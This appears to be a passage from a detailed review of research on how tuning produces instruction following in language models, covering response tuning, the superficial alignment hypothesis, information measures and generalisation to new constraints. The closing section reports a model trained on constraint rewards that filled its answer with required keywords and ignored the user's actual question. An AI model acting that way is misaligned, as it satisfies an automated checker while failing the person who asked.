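Another of their experiments tested a policy that applies only to some requests. They added 500 refusals to 1,000 Alpaca responses, without the harmful requests that the refusals answered. Gemma 2 9B then refused 88% of unsafe requests, up from 42% without the added refusals, while a version trained on the full pairs refused 92%. The model had to infer which requests to refuse, though the refusals helped by mentioning violence, crime or harm. It also refused 32% of harmless requests that resembled unsafe ones, compared with 28% for the version trained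 on pairs. The method worked less well on Mistral, which refused 49% of unsafe requests after response tuning, compared with 89% after training on pairs.

The responses can also come from outside an instruction dataset. An and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 news excerpts that GPT-4o had edited into a friendly, conversational style. The tuned model could explain how bees make honey and how to cook an omelette. GPT-4 rated its answers 3.24 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.12 for the base model and 4.00 for the model tuned on Alpaca's responses.

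### Tuning on a single task

Response tuning might work because it shows a model a broad range of good responses. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues tuned models on data whose responses would be wrong for almost any other request. They used five datasets:

- 374 requests for short Python programs, with the code
- 1,000 school mathematics problems, with worked solutions
- 571 poem titles, with the poems
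- 1,000 names of dishes, with recipes
- 1,000 pairs of chess players' ratings, with the moves of a game between them

Most of the models tuned on a single task, such as writing poems, gave fairly ordinary answers to other requests instead of repeating that task or producing nonsense. The table shows their win rates against the model tuned on LIMA's full pairs.

| Tuning data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
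|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The improvements are large, but all of these models did considerably worse than those tuned on LIMA's varied responses. The results may also be somewhat better than they would be in practice, because for each dataset the researchers chose the number of passes through the data that gave the best answers to a separate set of general instructions. Someone who only wanted a poetry generator would choose by the quality of the poems, and might get a model that was worse at other tasks.

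The chess-tuned model was the exception, responding to almost every request with the moves of a game, even when asked how US states got their names. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because chess games begin in so few ways. If nearly every training response starts with the same few tokens, the model can learn to produce them whatever the prompt contains, and after two moves it is likely to continue with a third. Chess was also the only dataset with no ordinary language in the prompts or responses, which may have contributed.

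The models used their trained style mainly on prompts that resembled their training data. Hewitt and colleagues showed this for the Llama model tuned on mathematics, using a measure of how similar texts are in meaning. On prompts very close to the training problems, the model used the dataset's style and its unusual notation for calculations. On most other prompts its answers looked normal, except that they still tended to end with four hash signs and a whole number, which is how the dataset marks a final answer. This happened even when the prompt was not about mathematics.

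The researchers therefore warn that a company that tunes a model for one narrow purpose should not assume the model will do only that, and should test it as carefully as it would a general chatbot.

### An adapter made of three rules

So many kinds of tuning produced instruction following that Hewitt and colleagues suspected the necessary change was very simple. Lin and colleagues had already found that a base model would choose most of the same tokens as a tuned one, but a small number of changes can still be hard to specify. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a weak chess engine that might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves. Working out which moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated.

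They therefore wrote the change by hand. Their adapter gives every token a score, and combines it with the base model's prediction as follows:

p(token) = p_base(token) × e^score / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. A score of zero leaves a token's relative probability unchanged, a positive score raises it and a negative score lowers it. Three rules set the scores:

- **Stop sooner.** The score of the token that ends the response rises by 0.06 with each token written. After 50 tokens this multiplies its relative probability by about 20, and after 100 tokens by about 400.
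- **Adjust 15 fixed tokens.** The adapter makes a few tokens less likely at every step, including "I", "We" and "should", which base models often used to begin mistaken refusals. The score for "I" divides its relative probability by about 150. Line breaks, the symbols for lists and headings, and exclamation marks become somewhat more likely.
- **Avoid repetition.** Every token that has already appeared gets a score of −1.5, which divides its relative probability by about 4.5.

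With this adapter, the untuned Llama 2 won 24.4% of comparisons against the instruction-tuned version, about as many as the best single-task model. Removing any one of the three rules lowered the win rate, to 10.4% without the rule about stopping, 14.3% without the penalty for repetition and 16.3% without the fixed adjustments.

None of the rules contains information about what an instruction means, so whatever connects the model's answer to the request must come from the base model. The result also suggests that the untuned model's 2.4% understates its ability. It sometimes failed by repeating itself or failing to stop, and a judge would mark down such a response even if it began with a sensible answer.

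The adapter is much weaker evidence that a base model will obey a stated rule. Of the paper's three sample answers, Hewitt and colleagues consider only the explanation of kickball really good. When asked how US states got their names, the model described the country's location, size and population instead. According to a comment in the published code, every response ended before 250 tokens, so the model would presumably fail if asked for a 500-word essay. The code also applies the repetition penalty to words in the instruction, which would make it harder to follow a rule that requires a particular keyword. A model can therefore win almost a quarter of these comparisons with an adapter that makes some of the simplest constraints harder to follow.

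### Consequences for the two views

Response tuning trains a model on responses without their instructions, yet the tuned model follows many instructions. The model must therefore have learned largely in pretraining which responses suit which requests. This contradicts a strong form of the disposition view, under which removing the instructions should have impaired instruction following far more.

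The single-task results also fit poorly with the narrow reading of the superficial alignment hypothesis, because a model tuned on poems answered questions in prose, although none of its tuning examples did so. They fit the broader reading, in which tuning selects the kind of text where people get what they ask for.

A weaker version of the disposition view is still possible. A base model may have learned in pretraining what it means to comply with a request, but comply only when the surrounding text makes that likely. Almost any tuning on helpful text could then make compliance the default. The single-task datasets would fit this account well, because all of them except chess pair something like a request, such as "Write a poem called" followed by a title, with text that fulfils it. Response tuning is harder to explain this way, although a list that begins "Here are some tips" implies that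 somebody asked for tips.

The results seem to conflict with the FLAN experiment, in which removing the instructions lowered performance by 18 points. But FLAN's control model still received the inputs and could learn to guess the task from them, a habit that would interfere with following instructions later. In response tuning, the instruction slot is empty, so the model learns no such habit. The FLAN tests also required a correct answer to a specific task, whereas AlpacaEval measures general helpfulness. No experiment has tested which explanation is right.

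How success is measured matters even more for invented rules, because a win rate can hide broken rules, as the ratings of LIMA's answers could. Neither study used IFEval, and the model tuned on LIMA's data was not a demanding opponent. The two studies show that a base model can become a reasonably helpful assistant without paired examples, but they don't show how often a response-tuned model would follow an invented rule, such as ending every sentence with the name of a river.

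### Instruction data in pretraining

These conclusions depend on what the base models saw in pretraining. If a developer included instructions and responses in the pretraining data, response tuning might only revive an earlier round of instruction tuning. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that this would make their results less surprising, and they could not rule it out for Llama 2. They included OLMo as a control because its developers had said publicly that they did not intentionally include instruction-tuning data in its pretraining. The results for the two models were nearly the same, so response tuning does not seem to need instruction data deliberately added to pretraining. An and colleagues also tested an OLMo model, and after response tuning it won 37% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned version.

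OLMo's pretraining text still contained requests and answers that people had posted online. An and colleagues suggest that models learn how to respond to instructions from material such as the question-and-answer threads on Stack Exchange, a common source of pretraining data. Many of LIMA's examples come from the same site, so OLMo may have seen some of those questions with their answers before the researchers deleted the questions. This is consistent with the claim that pretraining supplies the link between instructions and responses, but the link may come from many natural examples of people getting what they asked for rather than from a general understanding of language.

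For the models whose pretraining data is secret, An and colleagues argue indirectly that pretraining probably included little text in the chat template used for the test, because the untuned models gave acceptable answers to no more than 6% of instructions. But a model may have seen instruction data in another format. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that the Qwen 2.5 base models improved by about 60% on mathematics questions when the researchers removed the template. The paper's hypothesis is that Qwen's developers had pretrained the models on questions and answers joined as plain text. Such a model could do badly in an unfamiliar chat template despite extensive practice at answering questions.

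According to the report on *Olmo 3*, its developers deliberately removed chat markers from the instruction data for midtraining and separated the messages with blank lines instead. When they had included the markers, the base model produced them in its own answers. The scoring software could not read those answers, so the score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49% to zero. Testing only whether a model is familiar with chat markers would therefore not reveal that it was trained on this instruction data.

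The same report shows how much the OLMo family has changed since Hewitt and colleagues used it as a control. Midtraining for Olmo 3 included 14.8 million documents from the FLAN collection and 1.45 million from the data for Tülu 3, an earlier instruction-tuned model. Together, these are more than 15,000 times as many examples as in LIMA. The developers included this data to prepare the model for instruction tuning. A further 14% of the midtraining tokens were synthetic questions and answers.

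The selection of web pages for pretraining now also depends on instruction data. The Olmo 3 developers trained a classifier to recognize good text and used it to decide which pages to keep and repeat. Its positive examples came from sources such as OpenHermes, a synthetic dataset for training assistants, and WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Pages that resembled a chatbot's answers would therefore have been more likely to enter the pretraining data, although people may have written them for other purposes.

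Olmo 3's predecessor, OLMo 2, also saw instruction data in midtraining, including a pool of 17 billion tokens from FLAN, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that a growing number of mainstream models receive instruction data at this stage. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a method that replaces the usual pretraining text with pairs of instructions and answers made from ordinary documents. The researchers used these pairs to pretrain models with 1.8 billion parameters on as many as 300 billion tokens. If such a model followed instructions after response tuning, that could not show that the ability comes from ordinary text.

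A cleaner test would need a base model trained on almost no modern instruction data, and one now exists. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model pretrained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The filters missed some later text, since the model's output shows knowledge of the United Nations, but the corpus should contain very little text written for chatbots.

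The developers tuned talkie for conversation on pairs of instructions and responses made from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. They then trained it further with Claude, a modern model, as the judge of its responses, and the judge's average rating for instruction following rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The low starting point might mean that a model without modern instruction data needs more than light tuning, but it might also reflect the badly scanned pages talkie learned from or the narrow range of tasks in its first tuning data.

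Levine and colleagues did not try response tuning, but they did train a second model with the same design on modern web text. Comparing the two models after tuning both on the same set of old responses, with the instructions removed, would help show how much of the effect depends on modern pretraining data.

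## How much information tuning adds to a pretrained model

Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis have pointed to LIMA's 1,000 examples, URIAL's 1,011-token prompt and LoRA's small sets of added parameters. These are measured in different units, and nobody had specified how small a change must be to count as superficial, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues convert all three to bits. By their measurements, about 500 bytes can make a base model fairly good at school mathematics, while one base model needed about 3 megabytes to reach its best score for following stated constraints. Both amounts are tiny compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining. The disposition view, however, is about how many situations a change affects, which its size does not determine.

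Critics could also choose their own definition, because none had been given. Raghavendra and colleagues took the hypothesis to mean that performance should stop improving after a few examples. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* counts a change as superficial if it affects only the last layer of the network. Both found evidence against their version of the hypothesis, but someone with a different definition could accept their results and still believe the hypothesis.

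### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a task as a set of possible inputs, each with a probability, and a way to score outputs. In school mathematics, an input might be "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", for which "five" scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. They then define two lengths:

- C(T at score d) is the length of the shortest program that scores at least d on task T.
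- C(T at score d | model) is the same, except that the program can also read the model's weights.

Without a model, a program would have to contain everything about language and arithmetic that the task requires, so it would presumably be very long. If the program can use the model's weights without counting them toward its length, it only has to contain what turns the model into a good solver. The difference between the two lengths is how much information the model holds about the task. Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that for many useful tasks the first length is large and the second is small. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled cut-off for "small", so they report how the score rises with the length of the program.

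Nobody can compute either length exactly. If a 1,000-bit program works, the shortest one has at most 1,000 bits. Proving that no shorter program works would mean trying them all, but some would run forever, and no general method can identify those in advance. Every measured length is therefore an upper bound. The length without a model is even harder to estimate, because nobody knows how to write a good short program for these tasks from scratch. It is very plausible that these tasks are complex without a model, but this is an assumption because the experiments do not measure it.

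### Three kinds of program

The programs in the experiments are short Python scripts with a file of data. Standard software libraries count as part of the computer and add nothing to the length. The scripts adapt a base model in one of three ways:

- **Prompts.** The program puts a few worked examples before each question, in some cases with an explanation of the task, as URIAL does.
- **Compressed data.** The program contains training examples and tunes the model on them before it answers anything.
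- **Small weight changes.** The program contains the numbers in a finished LoRA adapter and adds them to the model.

Only the finished program counts, not the computation used to find it. The researchers use the base model itself to compress the text they store. The number of bits a text takes up is then its instruction-tuning loss in a different unit, so an example to which the model already assigns a high probability adds very little to the program.

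### What the programs achieved

Vergara-Browne and colleagues adapted SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B. They took each model from the end of its first pretraining stage, before the midtraining that gave Olmo 3 its instruction data. The mathematics problems come from the GSM8K benchmark.

| Model and task | Length of program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, mathematics | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
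| Olmo 3 32B, mathematics | 1.2 million bits (about 150 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, English to French | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.4, up from 22.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B, mathematics | 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) | 67.6%, its best |
| Olmo 3 7B, IFEval | 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) | 68.5%, its best |

Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. The script that runs a model with an empty prompt already takes 2,952 bits, so the program in the first row needed only about 1,400 more bits, or 176 bytes, to raise the score to 72.2%. That is too little data to teach arithmetic. The added bits presumably got the model to work through each problem and finish with an answer in the expected form.

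Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, compressed data among the medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest. This supports the paper's argument that the earlier results with examples, parameters and prompts are all evidence that short programs can adapt a model well.

### Why constraints cost more than mathematics

Olmo 3 7B needed five times as many bits for its best IFEval score as for its best mathematics score. This is surprising, because avoiding commas seems much easier than solving a word problem. The 3.1 megabytes would hold roughly the plain text of *War and Peace*, while an English sentence telling a model to obey every rule in the prompt would fit in 100 bytes. Other evidence suggests that post-training matters a great deal for constraints. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that base models come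 close to the best post-trained models with the same pretraining compute on tests of knowledge, but fall well short of them on hard mathematics and IFEval.

The comparison between constraints and mathematics is weak evidence that constraints are harder to learn. The order was reversed for SmolLM3, which reached its best IFEval score with little more than 10 million bits but needed 50 billion bits (about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model) for mathematics. The figures also count the bits needed to reach each task's highest score, and the last few points may account for most of those bits.

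The training data may have made following constraints seem to require more information than it does. IFEval has no training set, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues took 15,000 prompts with IFEval's kinds of constraint from the data for Tülu 3. They had a version of Olmo 3 32B write ten responses to each prompt and kept the correct ones, which left 37,000 examples. One example might be an explanation of bread in lower-case letters. A program that stores it has to use bits to encode which facts about bread to mention and in what order, although only the lack of capitals relates to the constraint. The solution to a mathematics problem involves fewer such choices.

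An adapter has a minimum size, even though it does not store the responses. The smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for Llama 3 8B has about 3 million parameters, or 48 million bits at the usual 16-bit precision, according to *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). Vergara-Browne and colleagues also used a kind of LoRA that can be smaller.

Morris and colleagues trained only a few numbers, which they multiplied by fixed random matrices to adjust weights throughout the network. With 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%, and it generally needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning makes a model learn every detail of the example responses, relevant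 or not, whereas a reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

This version of Qwen had already been instruction-tuned, so these results do not show that a base model needs only 26 bytes. The same model also scored 88.2% before any further training in another evaluation that Morris and colleagues quote, so much of the 15-point gain may come from matching the expected format. But the difference between the two training methods suggests the 3.1 megabytes for IFEval could be far above the true minimum. Nobody in these studies tried the 13-number method on constraints, although a program can check constraints as easily as it can check a sum.

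A model without pretraining can also score well above zero on IFEval. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied their methods to an Olmo network with random weights, the best result was 1.1% in mathematics but 26.6% on IFEval. Some IFEval constraints, such as a ban on commas, are easy to satisfy with nonsense.

### After post-training

The researchers repeated the measurements on the post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B. For these models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) brought almost no further improvement. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed a program 2,500 times as long to reach its best score on IFEval. The post-trained models also scored higher. SmolLM3 rose from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval and from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics.

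Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it much easier to reach. However, they note that the post-training of both models included the GSM8K training problems and data for the kinds of constraint that IFEval tests. The models had therefore already been trained on what the tests required, so a short program did not have to supply it. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on translation and on a dataset for natural language inference, but neither involves constraints. Although little information was needed after post-training, the post-training itself used a lot of data, about 180 gigabytes (45 billion tokens) for the Olmo 3 family. The figure of 10,000 bits applies to models that have already had such training, and it may not apply to a rule unlike any in that training.

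### Performance keeps rising with more examples

Raghavendra and colleagues tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on datasets of increasing size, from 100 examples to as many as 10,000, and tested them on mathematics, coding, questions that require combining facts, and IFEval. In every case, the score P rose with the number of examples D roughly according to a power law:

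P = a × D^(1/b)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the task, and a larger b means that extra data helps less. These values for Llama 3 8B are points on the paper's fitted curve, not individual test results.

| Tuning data and test | Score at 100 examples | Score at 5,000 examples | Effect of doubling the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems, GSM8K | 36 | 59 | 9% higher |
| Conifer, IFEval | 46 | 64 | 6% higher |
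| Dolly, IFEval | 38 | 46 | 3% higher |

Conifer is a dataset of prompts with many constraints, such as a request for advice that must cover eight listed points. Dolly's prompts are ordinary requests like "How do I start running?" On these curves, 100 examples from Conifer improved IFEval scores as much as 5,000 from Dolly. Training on general requests was thus a poor substitute for training on prompts with stated constraints, as LIMA's six examples had suggested. This counts against a strong form of the disposition view, in which any instruction data should teach a model to treat every rule as binding.

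A power law cannot continue forever, because no score can exceed 100%, and each curve is based on only a few dataset sizes. But the scores clearly did not level off after 100 examples. To find out what was still improving, the researchers had GPT-4o classify the mistakes Llama 3 models made in mathematics and in questions that combine facts. Formatting mistakes had nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept declining up to the full dataset. The researchers conclude that the hypothesis accurately describes how models learn style, but not how they learn to reason.

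Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their definition never required a few examples to bring a model to its best score. A short program may be enough to reach one score, while a higher score may require a very long one. Olmo 3 32B, for example, reached 78.4% in mathematics with a 150-kilobyte program, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. This answers the objection that performance keeps rising, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Without a limit on program length or a required score, almost any result could count as superficial to someone. The reply also leaves out the original claim that tuning teaches formats. A one-megabyte program could contain a new way of reasoning as easily as a new style, so the evidence on kinds of mistake still stands.

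Another experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues is closer to following rules in a prompt. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's knowledge cutoff and wrote questions that required combining each event with another fact. When the prompt stated the event, the base model answered 34% of the questions correctly, compared with 71% for a version tuned on 2,700 older questions and 48% for a version tuned on LIMA's examples. The tuning data contained nothing about the new events, so tuning must have improved how the model used information in its prompt. Some of the improvement may only be in the form of the answers, since the base model correctly answered only 49% of direct questions whose answers were in the prompt. Using a stated fact is also easier than following an arbitrary rule.

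### Changing only the output layer

The other critical study, *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, examined where in the network tuning makes its changes. A language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, and a final matrix converts that list into a score for every possible next token. The researchers froze all of a Llama 2 base model except this matrix, then trained a correction to the matrix so that the base model's probabilities matched those of the official chat version as closely as possible. The correction can change which words the model is likely to produce, but not how earlier layers combine information from different parts of the text.

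| Test | Base model | Corrected output layer | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Mathematics, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| True and informative answers, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| True and informative answers, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Most harmful rating, 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |

The correction removed all of the most harmful responses but recovered on average only 58% of the improvement in mathematics. It recovered about a quarter with Mistral models and two fifths with Qwen models. In one problem, a customer buys 3 dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices without multiplying them by the quantities. The corrected model wrote $204 + $160 + $330, which is right, but gave the total as $894 instead of $694. The chat version answered correctly. The researchers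 consider the step-by-step layout superficial and think correct addition requires something deeper.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to restrict "superficial" to changes in the last layer. When they trained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B, the resulting programs were longer and less accurate than their best ones. The output matrix of Llama 2 7B has about 131 million entries, so a full correction at 16 bits each would take roughly 260 megabytes, whereas Morris and colleagues' 26 bytes affect the whole network. A change that reaches every layer can therefore be much smaller than a change to the last layer alone.

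The reply succeeds if "superficial" means that a change contains little information. It does not undermine the finding that tuning changes more than the choice of output words, because that finding concerns how tuning works rather than how much information it adds. The study also did not test stated constraints. With the river rule, correcting the last layer could help only if the base model's earlier layers already represented that a sentence was about to end and that the prompt required a river there.

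### A small change with a wide effect

A short program can handle more inputs than a much longer one. In Python, code to reverse a piece of text takes about 20 characters and works on text of any length. A table of 10,000 words with their reversed spellings would be thousands of times longer and would fail on any word not in it.

The same is true of a program that adapts a language model. The definition of task complexity treats the user's prompt as part of the input, so the program does not have to contain the river rule or any information about rivers. It only has to make the model follow whatever rule the prompt states, which could take very few bits if the model can already interpret the rule. The program's low information content is therefore not evidence against the disposition view.

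*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains how very little data can select a broad behaviour. A model might respond to "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example can settle which kind of response to give. If a model is equally likely to be using any of m rules and an example fits only one of them, the example removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty. With 1,024 possible rules, that is 10 bits. If one of these rules were "do what the prompt requires", those 10 bits would select a behaviour that applies to an unlimited number of prompts.

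Their measure, excess description length, also excludes irrelevant detail in the training examples. It takes the number of bits the model needs to predict each example before training on it, subtracts the number the final model needs for a typical unseen example, and adds up the differences. Suppose the model needs 10, 6 and 5 bits for three examples, and the final model needs 4 bits for a typical unseen one. The excess is 6 + 2 + 1, or 9 bits. The other 12 bits are detail that the model still cannot predict after training, such as which fact about bread comes first, so they do not count as learning.

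*Bits That Count* applies this measure to several kinds of task, including instruction following. It reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits from a single example can often produce a large part of its best performance, while teaching a new ability takes orders of magnitude more bits. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* similarly finds that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a base model and a fully tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

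None of these measures can show what the added bits do. Donoway and colleagues warn that theirs does not distinguish understanding from pattern matching, since it measures only how much predictions improved. The few added bits could make the model follow the rules stated in the prompt, or they could select a familiar style of answer that happens to satisfy the test.

Success on new rules would help show whether tuning has a general effect or adds a separate habit for each rule. A short program has no room for an entry for every rule someone might invent, so if it made a base model obey many unfamiliar rules, its effect would have to be general. The IFEval result does not show this, because the benchmark has only 25 types of constraint and the training data was built around the same kinds. Divided equally, 3.1 megabytes leaves about 125 kilobytes for each type, which is ample space for a separate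 habit.

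## Training on stated constraints and testing on new ones

To find out whether training a model to follow some rules helps it follow others, researchers need to control which rules it trains on and test it on rules they left out. In such experiments, training on a wide variety of rules helps models follow new ones. But models usually improve more on the kinds of rules they were trained on, and even a small change to a rule from training can make a model break it.

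### Rewriting strings of letters

In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained small networks to replace one string of letters with another. Each input gives the string to find, its replacement and the text to search. Given "ab", "c" and "xaby", the correct output is "xcy". If "ab" occurs more than once, the network should replace only the first occurrence. The input always states the rule, so a network that has learned to use the stated rule can apply one that was not in its training data.

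The networks had the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but were much smaller. They had no pretraining, so any ability to apply a new rule had to come from the rewriting examples. Each network trained on a million examples, and the researchers varied how many different rules those examples contained.

Networks trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even though each rule appeared more than 3,000 times in training. Networks trained on 1,000 or more rules always learned to, even when there were so many rules that each had only a few examples. The change happened abruptly at around 400 rules. A likely explanation is that a network can memorize what to do for a few hundred rules, but with more rules it is easier to learn the general procedure. Zhang and colleagues did not examine the networks' internals to check this.

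In another version, some texts did not contain the string to be replaced, and the network had to return them unchanged. As with the exception in the river rule, the network had to decide whether the rule applied. Networks trained on few rules returned every text unchanged, so they were right only when the rule did not apply. Networks had to be trained on about 400 rules to handle both cases.

The variety of the rules mattered as well as their number. The researchers trained some networks only on strings with a regular structure, such as repeated letters ("aaabbb"), repeated patterns ("abcabc") or mirrored patterns ("abccba"). A network trained on one of these families could apply new rules from the same family, but its accuracy on less regular strings was zero. Training on both repeated letters and repeated patterns did not help, but training on all three families did, if there were enough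 rules.

The training texts also had to vary in how often the string to be replaced occurred. When it occurred exactly once in every training text, a network trained on 1,000 rules was right only 41% of the time on texts with between 1 and 20 occurrences. Accuracy was 94% when the training texts contained 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 occurrences.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a harder task, replacing a word in a sentence with another word written in a simple cipher. The prompt specified both words and how far to shift each letter. Llama learned only to leave a sentence alone when the rule did not apply, until its training data included enough rules for it to learn the replacement too. The researchers assume that Llama could already replace strings and shift letters. If so, it still needed training on varied rules before it would combine these skills when told to, as the disposition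 view would predict.

A longer version of the paper, *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), reports a similar benefit from variety in practical use. Models wrote better code when their tuning data also included instructions unrelated to programming.

These experiments test only a modest kind of novelty, because every rule for the small networks has the form "replace this with that", and the new rules change only what "this" and "that" are. A network that can apply all of them would still be unable to follow an instruction to delete every third letter.

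### Rewards from a checking program

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* describes IFBench, a benchmark that tests models on new types of constraints. Researchers led by the Allen Institute for AI wrote 58 constraints for the benchmark and another 29 for training. Each of IFBench's 300 prompts combines a request from a real user with one or two constraints. One constraint requires the response to contain two statements for every question, and another requires every nth word to be in French.

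The researchers trained models with reinforcement learning, in four steps:

1. They took a request from an instruction-tuning dataset and added one or more constraints, drawn from the 29 new types and the 25 in IFEval.
2. The model wrote 16 responses.
3. A program checked each response against each constraint and added up the rewards.
4. Training made a response more likely if its reward was above the average for that prompt, and less likely if it was below.

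Here, unlike in instruction tuning, obedience is the only thing that earns a reward, and the model sees no example responses.

IFEval measures how well the trained models follow familiar types of constraint, and IFBench measures how well they follow new ones. The table shows percentage scores on both benchmarks before and after training.

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
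|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, post-trained | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2, instruction-tuned | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | not tested | 87.8 | not tested | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | not tested | 88.2 | not tested | 54.1 |

The three tuned models improved by 15 to 28 points on IFBench, although none of its constraints were in the training data. They must have learned something more general than how to satisfy 54 types of constraint.

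Even so, the models scored 30 to 48 points lower on IFBench than on IFEval. The researchers attribute such gaps to overfitting: models have learned IFEval's constraints too specifically. But they also made IFBench difficult on purpose, so the gap reflects both the novelty of its constraints and their difficulty.

A comparison of two training methods provides better evidence that familiarity with the constraints matters. The researchers trained the same post-trained model on the same prompts, once with reinforcement learning and once with DPO, which trains a model to prefer one response over another. The preferred response satisfied every constraint, and the other broke at least one. Reinforcement learning scored ten points higher on IFEval, which tests familiar constraints (89.7% against 79.7%), but only about one point higher on IFBench, which tests new ones (30.6% against 29.3%).

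The two base models, which had no instruction tuning, did best on IFBench. Their lead may be because they were set up to reason before answering and could write much more text than the tuned models. But the result shows that a model can learn to follow new constraints from rewards alone, without examples of instructions paired with responses.

Part of the difficulty is satisfying a constraint while also answering the request. In a second version of IFBench, the model receives an existing answer, then a message asking it to rewrite that answer to fit a constraint. The trained Qwen2.5 7B scored 71.7% on this version, compared with 45.9% when the request and the constraint came in the same message.

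When IFBench appeared in 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50%. Their developers have since replaced them several times, so these scores are a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026. IFBench may also have become less useful for testing whether models can follow new constraints. The Allen Institute (Ai2, 2026) reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis added it to the index it uses to compare models. Developers now have a reason to train on similar constraints, and if they do, IFBench will test their models on familiar rules.

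### More types and wider ranges

The researchers measured the effect of variety by training models on their 29 new constraint types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of the types in IFEval. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, but adding IFEval types changed IFBench scores much less. Training on a constraint type therefore seems to help mostly with that type. The researchers still conclude that a larger and more varied set is better for new constraints.

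They also left whole categories of constraints out of training. IFEval scores fell the most when the model had no practice with length limits or required keywords. Leaving out rules about capital letters or easily detected formats made almost no difference, and the model still scored about 90%. It probably needed no practice to write in lower case, whereas keeping to a word limit requires tracking length while writing.

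Training on prompts with several constraints also helped. The models did best when their training prompts had up to five or six constraints, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts have at most two.

Another experiment varied the numbers inside familiar constraints. For the rule "at most N sentences", one model was trained on values of N from 20 to 40 and tested on values from 1 to 20. Models trained on separate ranges consistently did worse on IFEval than models trained on the test range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test values did about as well as those trained on the test range, and often better. The range would not have mattered if the models had simply learned to count up to whatever number the prompt stated. They learned a more general rule when the training values varied more, as with the number of occurrences in the string experiments.

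The training constraints also covered many of the skills that IFBench tests, including copying, counting and formatting text. The researchers designed the constraints to teach these skills because models were weak at them. On IFBench's constraints about words, the score of the model trained from Tülu 3 rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. The model could have become better at handling individual words without developing a stronger tendency to follow new rules.

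### When the constraint displaces the task

Rewarding only the constraints can make a model neglect the rest of the prompt. In one example, a user asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize its profit. The prompt also required at least 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted sections. The trained model wrote the required keywords in bold over and over and did not mention flowers or prices. Tülu 3's AlpacaEval score for general helpfulness fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after training.

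The researchers also had GPT-4.1 judge how well responses answered the underlying request, ignoring the constraint. It rated responses lower after training than before, on both IFEval and IFBench. The trained model therefore sacrificed quality even when the constraint was new to it. This suggests a general change in priorities, which is closer to the disposition view than to a collection of separately learned rules. But its answers to ordinary requests also got worse, so the training may just have damaged its writing.

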